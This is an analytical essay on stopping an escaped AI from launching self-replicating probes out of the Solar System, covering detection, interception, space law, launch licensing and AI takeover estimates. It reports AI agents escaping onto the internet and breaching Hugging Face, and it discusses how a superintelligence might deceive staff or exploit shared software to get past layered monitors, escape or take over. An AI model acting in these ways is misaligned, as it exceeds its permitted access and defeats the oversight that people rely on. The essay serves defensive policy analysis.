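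Industry also becomes easier to see as it grows, because nearly all the energy it uses ends up as heat. How much warning this gives depends on the growth rate. Ellery's factories triple in number every six months. If monitors could recognise the project once it had 100 factories, they would see it after about two years, more than four years before it reached its full size of 1.5 million factories. Sensors ten times less sensitive would detect it a year later. If the factories instead doubled every month, monitors with the original sensitivity would see the project in less than seven months, 14 months before it reached full size.

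Stone is only about 20% confident that anyone could hide the early stages of building a Dyson swarm, and he doesn't expect the secrecy to last long. His figure is a guess, with no calculation behind it. He says the first thousandth of a swarm takes at least 80% of the construction time. On his timetable of 20 to 60 years, the project would be small enough both to overlook and to stop for at least 16 years. But a rogue launch would be easier to hide than a swarm, because an AI could launch its probe long before its industry reached the scale of a swarm.

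After detecting a factory, people would still have to stop it. A crew or a robot can reach the Moon in a few days, but NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft took more than two years to reach the asteroid Bennu. Ellery's factories would multiply 81-fold in two years. People would therefore need craft already stationed in deep space, or an agreement to keep self-replicating industry close to the Earth until those craft were in place.

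### After the probe has left

A probe travelling at half the speed of light covers the distance to Neptune, about 4.5 billion kilometres, in 8.3 hours. Light from the probe takes another 4.2 hours to reach Earth, so people there see it pass Neptune's distance 12.5 hours after departure. By then it is at 1.5 times that distance. If they fire a laser immediately, the beam reaches the probe 25 hours after departure, at three times Neptune's distance.

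In general, suppose the image shows where the probe was *t* hours after departure, and people fire as soon as the image arrives. For a probe moving at a constant fraction *f* of light speed, the beam reaches it after

*t* × (1 + *f*) / (1 − *f*) hours

At half light speed this is 3*t*, and at 99% of light speed it is 199*t*. The table applies the same reasoning to several departures, including slower ones in which the craft accelerates. All figures are illustrative calculations, and times are measured from departure.

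| How the probe leaves | It passes Neptune's distance | Earth sees it pass | A beam fired then arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 99% of light speed | 4.2 hours | 8.4 hours | 35 days |
| At 50% | 8.3 hours | 12.5 hours | 25 hours |
| At 10% | 42 hours | 46 hours | 51 hours |
| Accelerating at Earth's gravity | 11.1 days | 11.3 days | 11.4 days |
| Accelerating at a hundredth of that | 111 days | 111 days | 111 days |

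Nobody could design and build a weapon in 12 hours, so the telescopes, the laser and its power supply would have to exist already. Somebody would also need the authority to fire. Even then, the laser might miss. In the half-light-speed case, the beam would reach the probe nearly 17 hours after the light used to aim it had left the probe. A sideways push of one-thousandth of Earth's gravity over that time would move the probe about 13,000 kilometres, roughly the diameter of the Earth.

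Stationing interceptors in the outer Solar System would shorten the delay, but a probe can leave in any direction. If each interceptor could guard a circle a million kilometres in radius, covering the whole sphere at Neptune's distance would take about 80 million interceptors. Guarding only the direct routes to the nearest stars would take far fewer, but it would work only if the AI used one of those routes.

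People can stop a laser-pushed probe without hitting it, by blocking the beam as in Stone's example or by disabling the laser. To bring a sail to half light speed at an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity, the laser would have to shine for about 200 days. Disabling it after a month would leave the probe with a fraction of its intended speed. But at a thousand times that acceleration, the laser would finish in about five hours. If the probe also needed the laser for braking, the AI would have to keep control of the laser for years or decades after the launch. Some sails could instead brake using the destination star's light, though only from modest speeds.

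A craft with its own engine has no such external weakness, so people would have to hit the craft itself. A heavy one would be very bright and slow to get away. If the 4,800-tonne fusion craft from the earlier calculation accelerated at a hundredth of Earth's gravity, its exhaust would at first carry about 6 trillion watts, nearly a third of humanity's energy use, and it would need about ten years to reach a tenth of light speed. People could hardly miss it, and might have time to send something faster. A tiny probe that leaves at full speed would be hardest to intercept, and the best time to stop it is while the AI is still building the enormous launcher it would need.

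The same timing problem explains why Forethought wants a superintelligent monitor, the "nightwatchman", on board from the start. A monitor sent later might never catch up, or might arrive after a colony had grown strong enough to defeat it. The proposal would exempt probes that travel very slowly or carry nothing that can replicate, but nobody yet knows where the threshold for danger lies. The nightwatchman would also stop colonies from sending out unapproved probes. It would not stop an AI that built its probe in secret, because such an AI would launch it without the monitor.

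### Could debris close the way out?

A more drastic way to stop rogue launches would be to prevent anything from leaving Earth, which space debris might do. When objects in orbit collide, they break into fragments that cause further collisions. Above a certain density of objects, this process could become self-sustaining, which is called Kessler syndrome. Moorhouse investigated whether debris could become dense enough, by accident or by design, to stop rockets from leaving.

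At present the danger to a departing rocket is tiny. Moorhouse estimates one fatal collision per two million launches, because a rocket spends only about eight minutes in the crowded part of low orbit, where a satellite stays for years. He compares it with running across a chaotic highway instead of driving along it for several days. If a rocket suffers *C* fatal collisions on average, its chance of getting through is

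e^(−*C*)

Under very pessimistic assumptions about the aftermath of an accidental cascade, *C* is 0.25, so about 78% of rockets would get through and each successful launch would cost about 28% more. Operating satellites would become far more expensive, but people could still leave Earth.

Deliberate debris could in principle be worse. By Moorhouse's figures, an operator would need about 1,000 unprotected rockets to have a better-than-even chance of getting one through if *C* were 7, and more than two million if it were 15. Sending more rockets soon becomes impractical, but shielding works much better. A shield that stops 99% of otherwise fatal impacts cuts *C* a hundredfold, and shielding has to improve only in proportion to the amount of debris. Moorhouse therefore thinks it more likely than not that the escaping rocket ultimately has the advantage. He describes his note as rough, and his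 main uncertainties include how well shields would perform against the worst debris.

When Moorhouse summarised the work in *Could space debris block access to outer space*, one reader asked whether a well-resourced actor could armour its spacecraft, and he agreed that this was a big reason he wasn't alarmed. Another thought debris was most likely to matter early in a world war, when the side with weaker satellites would have an incentive to destroy everyone's. The same reader wondered whether a debris cascade might help by making humanity think for longer before settling space, but Moorhouse doubted that it would trap civilisation for any meaningful time. A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that debris in low orbit eventually falls back to Earth. Moorhouse accepted this, but fragments above 600 kilometres can stay up for many years, long enough to affect a race. He now considers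 debris much less important for humanity's long-term prospects than he first supposed.

Debris would be a poor defence against a rogue launch. It would destroy many of the satellites people need for monitoring, and would do nothing about an AI that had already left. Moorhouse thinks it very implausible that the world would agree to close off space because it couldn't verify what rockets were carrying. If he is right that debris cannot seal off the Earth, an AI that left first could not easily use it to prevent people from pursuing it.

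### Who would control the exits?

Moorhouse did not examine other ways of blocking launches, such as shooting rockets down as they climb, but he says these could be far more effective. Militaries already study such methods as a defence against nuclear missiles. One reader imagined a dense grid of armed satellites. Rockets rising from the ground would be fragile targets, and the satellites would have better solar power than their opponents on the ground. But the satellites would have to spread out around the planet, while their opponents could launch everything at one point to try to break through.

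A system like this could stop a rogue launch from Earth, but its owner could also use it to stop everyone else's launches. In Moorhouse's most worrying scenario, somebody sends out what Toby Ord calls a "totipotent" craft, one that is self-sustaining and could eventually achieve anything humanity on Earth could. The owner then blocks other launches and claims space without competition. Rivals would resist while they still could, and they might launch their own craft in time, which would only have to delay the leader. Moorhouse adds that anyone strong enough to defeat the rest of the world in such a struggle could probably have seized control on Earth directly. But a government that had openly built the same equipment to protect against rogue AI would meet less resistance, because other countries might have helped pay for it.

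A shield that could destroy any rocket could also destroy other countries' nuclear missiles, and rivals who expected to lose their deterrent might attack before it was finished. An AI could seize the shield as well. With the illustrative values used earlier, even a shield that stopped every rogue launch would do more harm than good if it raised the probability of takeover by more than 0.45 percentage points, which a weapons system covering the whole planet could easily do.

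Several governments could share control of the weapons so that none could fire alone. That would work against a factory that takes years to grow, but a probe that passes Neptune in eight hours would leave them little time to agree. Having less time also increases the pressure to let an AI decide. Sensors carry much less of this risk than weapons because a telescope network can warn everyone of a launch but can't be used to stop one.

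The nightwatchman raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it would have to be stronger than anyone in the colony it watched. Forethought acknowledges that a bad set of rules might become permanent, and that a single bug in identical monitors could endanger every colony at once. Varying the designs would protect against a shared bug but make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, and would probably oppose its own proposal unless it became possible to guarantee that a monitor would enforce only a few narrow rules.

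### Would a superintelligence get past the monitors?

A superintelligent AI might understand a monitoring system better than the people who built it. It could look for faults in the software or deceive the staff, and it would need to succeed only once. But even such an AI would need a great deal of energy to launch a heavy craft, and the industry behind the launch would give off heat. Monitoring based on mass and heat is therefore harder to defeat than monitoring based on judgments about what a program is for. People would have a reasonable chance of stopping an AI that needed hundreds of tonnes of equipment, but very little chance if it needed only 30 grams.

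Adding more layers of monitoring may help less than expected if the layers share a weakness. Suppose that launch inspection, surveillance in space and interception each catch 80% of attempts, and that their failures are independent. Only 0.8% of attempts would succeed. If there is also a 10% chance that the AI has disabled all three layers by compromising software they share, the success rate rises to 10.7%. A fourth layer that relies on the same software would reduce it only to 10.1%. Sensors that rival governments build separately, with different hardware and software, would help more. These numbers are illustrative, but a shared weakness is a realistic worry because people would probably use similar AI systems to run every layer.

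Defenders could have superintelligent help too, from an aligned AI on Earth or something like Forethought's nightwatchman, but they can rely on it only if alignment research succeeds.

Even imperfect monitoring could change what an AI attempts. In the earlier example, an AI preferred a 40% chance of a successful launch to a 5% chance of taking over, even though it valued a launch only 20% as much as a takeover. If monitoring cut its chance of a successful launch below 25%, it would attempt a takeover instead. That would be better for the long-term future, because a 40% chance of losing half the universe is an expected loss of 20%, whereas a 5% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 5%. People who care mainly about those alive today might disagree, because the monitoring would have led an AI that was about to leave Earth to try to conquer it.

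## What do space law and launch licensing control now, and what could be added?

Space law mostly controls who may launch a rocket, use a radio frequency or leave debris in orbit. Neither the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on space, nor the American rule on what a rocket may carry has a provision on self-replicating machines, AI control of spacecraft or departure for another star. Regulators could use some of their existing powers against a rogue launch, but only if they already suspected one.

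### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty dates from 1967, and all the major spacefaring countries have joined it. Article II bars countries from making the Moon or any other celestial body their territory by claiming, using or occupying it. Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of them. According to UNOOSA, the United Nations office for space affairs, the treaty also makes countries liable for damage their space objects cause, requires them to avoid harmful contamination of space, and bans them from stationing weapons of mass destruction there.

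The Outer Space Treaty sets no outer boundary, so on its face it covers Alpha Centauri as well as the Moon. But it is poorly suited to a rogue launch. Article II prohibits nations from appropriating space, and an AI acting for itself is not a nation. A country whose rocket carried the probe might have to pay for damage to other countries, but nobody owns the galaxies the probe might take, so nobody could claim compensation for them. Article VI is more useful because it requires governments to supervise their companies' space activities continuously, which gives them a legal reason to ask who or what is controlling the companies' machines.

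Governments have also interpreted Article II as allowing mining. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets Americans own and sell what they extract from an asteroid, but disclaims US sovereignty over the asteroid itself. Wikipedia's *Outer Space Treaty* names Luxembourg, Japan, China, India and Russia among the countries introducing similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, also state that extraction is not in itself national appropriation.

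The distinction between owning an asteroid and owning its metal makes sense for a company that removes a few tonnes, but it means little for self-replicating machines that could take the whole asteroid apart without anyone claiming it. MacAskill notes in *How to make the future better* that nobody has settled which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. He thinks the likely result is "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs the resources first holds them indefinitely.

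### Who checks an American launch

American licensing matters more than any other country's because SpaceX launches most of the world's spacecraft. Three agencies share responsibility for licensing, and none reviews a mission as a whole.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries. It also reviews payloads and can refuse one that would endanger public health and safety, property, or US national security, foreign policy interests or international obligations. According to its *Payload Reviews*, the FAA consults the Defense Department, the State Department and NASA, but does not review the US government's own payloads.

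eCFR's *Payload review and determination*, the government's continuously updated online text of the rule, lists what an applicant must disclose. The list includes the payload's function, size, weight and composition, any hazardous or radioactive material, its explosive potential, its intended operations and any encryption. No item concerns whether the payload can copy itself, whether an AI will control it or whether it will leave the Solar System. Applicants do have to state when the payload will leave the licensee's control, but this refers to the moment when the rocket releases it.

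An honest applicant with a self-replicating lunar factory would reveal it when describing the payload's function. The FAA could then demand more information and refuse the launch on national security grounds. But an applicant could describe the same machine as a mining robot, either by lying or because their AI had changed the design without their knowledge.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio frequencies that satellites use and sets rules on debris. In July 2026 it adopted a faster licensing system, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adopts Landscape-Shifting Space Licensing Overhaul*, a legal briefing. If an application meets fixed criteria, the FCC now presumes that approving it is in the public interest. Most licences will last 20 years by default.

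Two senior members of the House Science Committee, one from each party, objected that the FCC's rules on collision safety went beyond its powers over radio. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, replied that it could regulate debris to protect communications equipment in space, as Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order* (2026) reports. A rule about AI control would be harder to defend on that basis. The FCC's powers also depend on the use of radio, and a probe that never contacted Earth would not need a frequency.

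The Department of Commerce licenses satellites that observe the Earth, but no agency has clear authority over newer activities such as refuelling or manufacturing in orbit. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) describes a decade of failed attempts to choose an agency. The department now proposes a Space Commerce Certification, which may cover in-space manufacturing, orbital computing and lunar operations, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Proposes ‘Space Commerce Certification’ Process* (2026). An AI could use all three to prepare a rogue launch.

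The certification is a weak safeguard against that. Companies can choose whether to apply, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has promised a "presumption of approval". The department began recruiting companies for a pilot in August, but the pilot's certificates will have no direct legal effect, as Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026) explains. Mondaq's *Cleared For Launch* (2026) argues that the department calls the scheme voluntary to avoid the public consultation that formal rules require. The proposal also suggests that the FAA could accept a certificate in place of its own review of national security and treaty obligations, the grounds it would most likely use against a suspicious payload.

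Other recent changes favour more launches and lighter review. A presidential memorandum sets a goal of more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year from American sites by 2030. In September the FCC exempted space activities from certain federal environmental rules (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*). In a filing that March, SpaceX (2026) had argued that an FCC environmental review would be redundant because the FAA, NASA and the military already examine launches. Each agency may likewise assume that another has reviewed AI control.

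### Computing moves into orbit

In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, an AI developer founded by SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk. Days earlier, SpaceX had asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the network as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the energy of its star, as a full Dyson swarm would allow.

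The FCC approved SpaceX's Starmind satellite network on 25 November. Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed it. Concerns in the official filing included collisions, failed disposal and possible casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). SpaceX promised to check its satellites at low altitude before raising them to their final orbits.

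IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) lists the deadlines set by the licence. The table compares the rates needed to meet them with the 4,522 payloads that reached orbit worldwide in 2025. The rates are calculated assuming that SpaceX only just meets each deadline and never has to replace a satellite.

| Deadline | Satellites required | Average launched per year since the previous deadline | Compared with all payloads in 2025 |
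|---|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | – | – |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 11 times |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 | 29 times |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 55 times |

Mathur reports in *Data centres in space?* that Amazon suggested the full deployment could take centuries. At the world's 2025 launch rate, it would take about 221 years. SpaceX expects to begin as early as 2028, but the approval does not show that it can finish. Still, even a tenth of the planned network would greatly change the work of payload inspectors. At the pace of the last two years in the table, they would have to clear nearly 700 satellites a day, and could easily miss one altered satellite among so many similar ones.

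Google is at a much earlier stage. On 1 October it launched a test satellite with four of its AI chips and solar panels rated at about one kilowatt. Google will use it to test how well the chips withstand launch, radiation and extreme temperatures, according to WAM's *Google launches Project Suncatcher satellite to test solar-powered AI computing in space* (2026). It plans to launch two more in 2027 to test laser links between them, as Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* reports. Google thinks orbital computing might become feasible around 2035 if launch costs, now between $1,500 and $2,900 per kilogram, fall to about $200.

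Cooling is another obstacle, since a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators, or about 20 hectares. This is a serious objection to a single enormous facility, but a less serious one to SpaceX's plan to spread the computers over many satellites, each of which radiates its own heat.

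These projects could put AI models, the computers that run them, their power supply and the rockets under one owner. An AI that gained control of SpaceX's systems would then have much of what it needed to launch hardware, and would not have to deceive a separate launch company.

Neither project includes an engine for interstellar travel or anything that mines raw materials or copies itself, and every replacement part has to come from Earth. If SpaceX finished Starmind and each satellite collected 100 kilowatts, an illustrative figure, the network would collect 100 billion watts. Using light to accelerate a perfectly reflective sail at the same rate as Earth's gravity takes about 1.5 billion watts per kilogram, so that would in principle be enough for a sail of more than 60 kilograms.

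But the satellites could not deliver that power to a sail. Their lasers are for communication, and even a beam from a mirror a metre wide would spread to more than a million kilometres across before the sail reached half the speed of light. A propulsion laser would need an enormous array of precisely coordinated mirrors. Starmind's 100 billion watts is also only about one part in four million billion of the Sun's output, so it would be a very small first step towards a Dyson swarm.

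SpaceX had also asked for permission to send some old satellites out of Earth orbit and into orbit around the Sun, instead of burning them up in the atmosphere. The FCC postponed a decision because it lacked enough information about the disposal plan, according to Head Topics' *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay*, whose headline wrongly names OneWeb, a rival company. The reported reasons concern debris, but for a satellite full of AI chips, regulators should also check that the computers no longer work. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, still lists as an open question how existing laws and treaties apply to data centres in space.

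### Delaying extraction and settlement

MacAskill suggests postponing large-scale resource extraction and settlement in space, to keep a country or company from turning a temporary lead into permanent dominance. Governments could ban certain uses of space, require international approval for them, or discourage them. The restrictions might take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

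A trigger makes agreement easier because nobody has to give up anything now, but it could leave very little time to act. If space industry tripled every six months, like Ellery's lunar factories, it would grow from 1% of the size of the Earth's economy to matching it in just over two years. If it doubled every month, this would take less than seven months. Governments would therefore need to agree on the rules and how to enforce them before the trigger occurred.

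A delay would make preparations for a rogue launch easier to spot, because any large factory in space would be suspicious. But it would also leave the Solar System empty for an escaped AI to exploit. A delay therefore helps most if people use the time to build sensors and prepare interceptors. An agreement that prevented this work could make a rogue launch easier.

MacAskill also proposes a narrower clause in new laws and treaties that would require international agreement or proof of a scientific purpose for travel beyond the Solar System. He thinks it might meet little resistance, since almost nobody plans such a journey. But NASA has already put five craft on paths out of the Solar System, so the clause would need an exemption for craft like these. Voyager 1, for example, travels at about 17 kilometres a second and would take more than 70,000 years to cover the distance to Alpha Centauri.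 A self-replicating probe could also have a scientific purpose, so the ability to replicate is a better test than the mission's purpose.

Such a clause would mainly make the law clearer. Officials who discovered an unauthorised interstellar craft would not have to argue about whether its owner had a right to launch it, though the clause would not help them find the craft.

### Agreements that expire

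MacAskill recommends that major new laws expire after perhaps 20 years unless legislators renew them, because nobody yet knows enough to write permanent rules for the galaxy. He cites Intelsat as a precedent, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on a permanent arrangement started five years later and took four years to reach one.

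That was quick for diplomacy, but nine years is longer than Ellery's lunar industry would need to grow from one factory to 1.5 million. An expiry date could also come at a bad time, because a country that expected to be ahead in 2046 would have a reason to block renewal and wait. MacAskill mentions that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, so that it kept pace with AI. If the world's computing power doubled every year, a law set to expire after 20 years of computation at today's rate would last about four years.

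For launches, it would be safer to put an expiry date on permissions than on the ban. A company's right to run a lunar factory would lapse unless regulators renewed it, while the ban on unapproved interstellar launches would stay in force until governments agreed to replace it. The FCC's new default for satellites instead favours longer permissions, with licences that last 20 years. A licence issued now would run until 2046, and Stone thinks construction of a Dyson swarm could begin as early as 2035.

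Short permissions make investors less willing to pay for a mine they might lose in five years, and they let a government use renewals to punish critics or favour friends. Fixed safety criteria would limit that abuse, but regulators would have to revise them as AI improved.

### Keeping factories dependent on Earth

Governments could also limit self-replicating industry directly. A complete ban would be hard to define, because any well-equipped factory can make some of its own parts. A more practical rule might allow factories in space to make most of their components but require them to import a few essential ones, such as computer chips.

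The imports would limit growth. If, for illustration, each of Ellery's 10-tonne factories needed 1% of its mass from Earth, building 1.5 million of them would take 150,000 tonnes of deliveries, or 1,500 flights carrying 100 tonnes each. People could notice an unexpected order for parts long before deliveries reached that total, and could stop the expansion by withholding the parts. The first few factories would need only a few hundred kilograms, so inspectors would still have to watch for small stockpiles.

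The rule would remove much of the appeal of self-replicating factories, which is that they can expand without expensive supplies from Earth. A rule about chips would also conflict with Ellery's plan to print circuits in space. An AI that could design better factories might also find a substitute for the restricted component. The limit therefore works best for slowing legitimate industry and keeping it under human control, and gives much less protection against a machine that an AI has designed to escape.

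It also would not protect against a 30-gram replicator launched directly from Earth. Preventing that launch would require controls on the laboratories that could make such a device, as well as on factories in space.

### AI conditions in licences

The most immediate option is to add AI security conditions to the licences that companies already need. An operator might have to show that no AI can change a spacecraft's course without human approval, that outsiders have tested its security, and that people can shut the computers down through a separate channel. It might also have to report AI incidents.

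The shutdown channel could build on Starmind's radio backup. Starmind's satellites will normally communicate by laser, but the FCC allows them to use radio for commands if the lasers fail, according to Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026). A backup that runs on separate software could also let people regain control from an AI that had taken over the laser network, but not if the same AI managed both. SpaceX already has to report close approaches between satellites twice a year, and a duty to report AI incidents would fit into that routine, though those reports would have to come much faster.

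The conditions could reduce the risk of an AI takeover on Earth as well as the risk of a rogue launch, because an AI that seized a network of orbital computers might use it to attempt a takeover. They would also cost far less than a fleet of interceptors. SpaceX does not have to operate its first satellite until 2033, so it has years to build in the safeguards.

It is difficult to find an agency with both the authority and the expertise to impose such requirements. The FAA can consider national security, but it is an aviation regulator with little reason to employ AI specialists. The FCC would again face the dispute over its powers, and Commerce's certification is voluntary. Congress could resolve this by naming one agency to assess AI control and requiring the others to consult it.

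Companies may offer commitments instead. The FCC accepted SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation as sufficient to address concerns about optical astronomy. The astronomers objected that the licence did not formally require this coordination. Such a promise may be enough for a problem that people can correct later, but it is poor protection against an AI that might get only one chance to leave.

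### Enforcing the rules

A country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice, and the treaty created no body to enforce its rules on members. Any new agreement would therefore depend on other countries' willingness to respond when a member cheats or leaves. MacAskill describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would prefer that everyone went slowly but fears its rival will secretly speed up. He is more hopeful where countries can see each other's actions and respond over many years.

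A simple calculation shows why repeated contact helps. Suppose an agreement is worth *c* a year to a country while it lasts and *p* a year after it collapses, and that cheating brings a single extra gain of *g*. If the country gives each year a fraction *δ* of the weight it gives the year before, it does better to comply as long as

*g* ≤ *δ* × (*c* − *p*) / (1 − *δ*)

With an illustrative *δ* of 0.95, the right-hand side is 19 times the annual loss from a collapse. Few ordinary violations would be worth that much. But if cheating let a country capture most of the Sun's energy, *g* could be enormous, and its rivals might be unable to punish it afterwards. Cooperation is therefore easiest to maintain early, while no country can win outright. A limit on the number of factories or launches is better than a ban on seizing the Solar System, because countries can detect and respond to small violations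 before they become decisive.

Companies are easier to control than countries because they need launch sites, customers and bank accounts. A government can suspend a company's licence or seize its equipment. But the company might move to a country with weaker rules. Suspending a dominant company would also hurt the government, so officials may hesitate to ground the only one that can launch their satellites. Tokos notes that Starlink's main rivals, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, rely on SpaceX's rockets. She also reports that researchers have compared dominant space companies to the chartered trading companies of the seventeenth century, which used gaps in regulation to gain influence over diplomacy.

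Courts cannot fine an AI outside human control, and it has no licence to revoke, but law can still affect the people and companies whose help it needs. For example, the law could require a launch company to check a customer's identity or a laser operator to question an unusual order. These duties would be most useful against an AI that still had to buy or steal what it needed. Once the AI had its own factories, only physical force or a bargain could stop it.

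Some AIs might prefer a legal route to launching. MacAskill suggests making takeover less attractive to AI systems by, among other things, letting them seek payment for their work and giving them worthwhile things to do besides working for humans. The same idea might apply to launches. An AI that wanted only one star, and trusted people to grant it one eventually, would have less reason to risk an escape. The offer would not deter an AI that wanted every galaxy. MacAskill also warns that granting AIs too many rights too early could make people more likely to lose control.

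## Is it enough to prevent takeover on Earth first?

Space rules work only while people are in charge of enforcing them, so the best way to protect access to the stars may be to keep control of Earth. On this view, people should put nearly all their effort into preventing AI takeover now and deal with rogue launches later. Even some specialists in space governance find this persuasive. Whether this is right depends on how much time people will have to prepare for launches after bringing AI on Earth under control.

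### The case for Earth first

A rogue launch requires an AI that can build a probe, wants to send one and has escaped human control. Alignment work aims to remove the motive, computer security makes it harder for the AI to copy itself onto machines its developer doesn't run, and oversight gives people a chance to catch it preparing a launch. These measures also make takeover on Earth less likely, whereas inspecting rockets does little to prevent it.

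A small model shows how much this overlap matters. Let *M* be the probability that a capable AI with goals of its own escapes human control, *a* the probability that it then takes over, and *b* the probability that it launches a probe if it fails to take over. If a takeover costs humanity the whole reachable universe and a launch costs a share *L*, the expected lost share is

*M* × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *b* × *L*]

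Setting *M* to 20%, *a* to 50%, *b* to 9% and *L* to one half reproduces the earlier illustrative figures of a 10% chance of takeover and a 1% chance of a rogue launch if there is no takeover. The expected lost share is then 10.45%. Lowering *M* from 20% to about 19.1% would reduce this loss as much as eliminating rogue launches, because it makes both disasters less likely.

Waiting could also improve the space work. An AI that people trusted could work out how small a replicator can be, design sensors to find one and help draft treaties, probably better than anyone can today. Moorhouse notes that transformative AI may well arrive before widespread space settlement, which seems to need the automated engineering that AI would provide. Such AI might also change politics so much that space rules written beforehand no longer had any effect.

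Finally, a takeover would make every treaty and licence useless. But this lowers the expected value of launch controls only in proportion to the probability of takeover, so even at 50% they keep half their value. The main reasons to put Earth first are therefore that the two dangers have a common source and that trustworthy AI could help later.

Stone, who works on space governance, also regards AI alignment as the most tractable work to do now. Depending on the day, he puts the probability that the galactic dangers he warns about exist and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20% to 70%.

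Stone (2025), in *Space Governance is not a cause area*, had already argued that his field mainly supports work on other problems. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, usually use "cause area" to mean a problem they can compare with others. Stone thinks space governance is more like international policy, an expertise that helps people prevent wars or pandemics. He says AI is different because it is an existential risk in itself, with a clear outcome to avoid. He published the post as an unrefined draft and admitted that he kept changing his mind. When a commenter called space governance mostly a background consideration, Stone objected that it has pressing problems of its own, such as rival American and Chinese plans for a base at the Moon's south pole.

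His description fits everyday space policy better than rogue launches, since a rogue launch is also a specific outcome to avoid. But an AI that people had failed to control would cause the launch, so by Stone's reasoning, the problem belongs to AI safety, with space experts in a supporting role.

80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, also ranks space governance below its top priorities. Moorhouse's profile for the organisation rates it "sometimes recommended". According to the profile, working on space governance could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but good opportunities are scarcer than in the top-ranked fields. One of the main objections the profile lists is that shaping the arrival of transformative AI could matter much more.

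### How likely is takeover?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform, as Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

Two months later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he was supporting Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company to raise the alarm. Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one, Fortune (2026) reports. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that the estimate is his own, not Anthropic's. He considers the risk from current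 models low.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives lower figures for a different event. In May and June, before the Hugging Face breach, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

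A third set of figures comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety. In February, 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The table gives the median answer for each group.

| Who made the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | next ten years | over 10% |
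| Expert panel, slow progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | by 2030 | 0.08% |
| | | by 2050 | 1% |
| | | by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | by 2030 | 1% |
| | | by 2050 | 5% |
| | | by 2100 | 10% |
| Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | before 2100 | 25% |

Hubinger's estimate works out to a little over 1% a year, and the panel's figure for 2050 under rapid progress to about 0.2% a year, for a less extreme event. People who have thought hard about AI therefore disagree by at least a factor of five, and the real gap is wider. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

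None of the figures in the table is exactly the probability of takeover. An AI could take control and leave people alive, so the chance of takeover should be higher than the chance that AI kills everyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. If Hubinger agreed, his estimate would imply a chance of takeover above 40%, but he may think survivors are much less likely. The expert panel's estimate for catastrophe may include disasters without a takeover, such as a terrorist using AI to build a weapon, and it leaves out takeovers that kill few people. The summit's question comes closest in wording, but it covers every cause, and its respondents already thought these risks deserved their careers. One commenter on the results directly estimated a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years.

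The illustrative 10% for *T* lies within this range. Takeover would be a small problem only if the figure were much lower, closer to the panel's 2% for slow progress, and even 2% would be a high risk for a disaster on this scale.

### What the estimates imply about launches

No estimate in the table concerns an AI leaving Earth. MyJoyOnline notes that Hubinger did not explain how he thought AI might wipe people out, so we can't infer anything definite about factories or rockets from his figure. The Hugging Face breach is evidence that AI agents can get past software barriers, but those agents did not have the machinery needed to smelt lunar rock.

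There is an indirect connection, though. An AI that killed everyone and wanted to keep running would need robots to operate its power stations, mines and chip factories, which make up much of the industry a heavy interstellar craft requires. Anyone who expects AI to be capable of this within ten years should probably expect it to be able to build probes soon after. But by then the AI would already control the Earth, and launch controls would be useless. An estimate like Hubinger's is therefore a reason to raise *T* much more than *R*.

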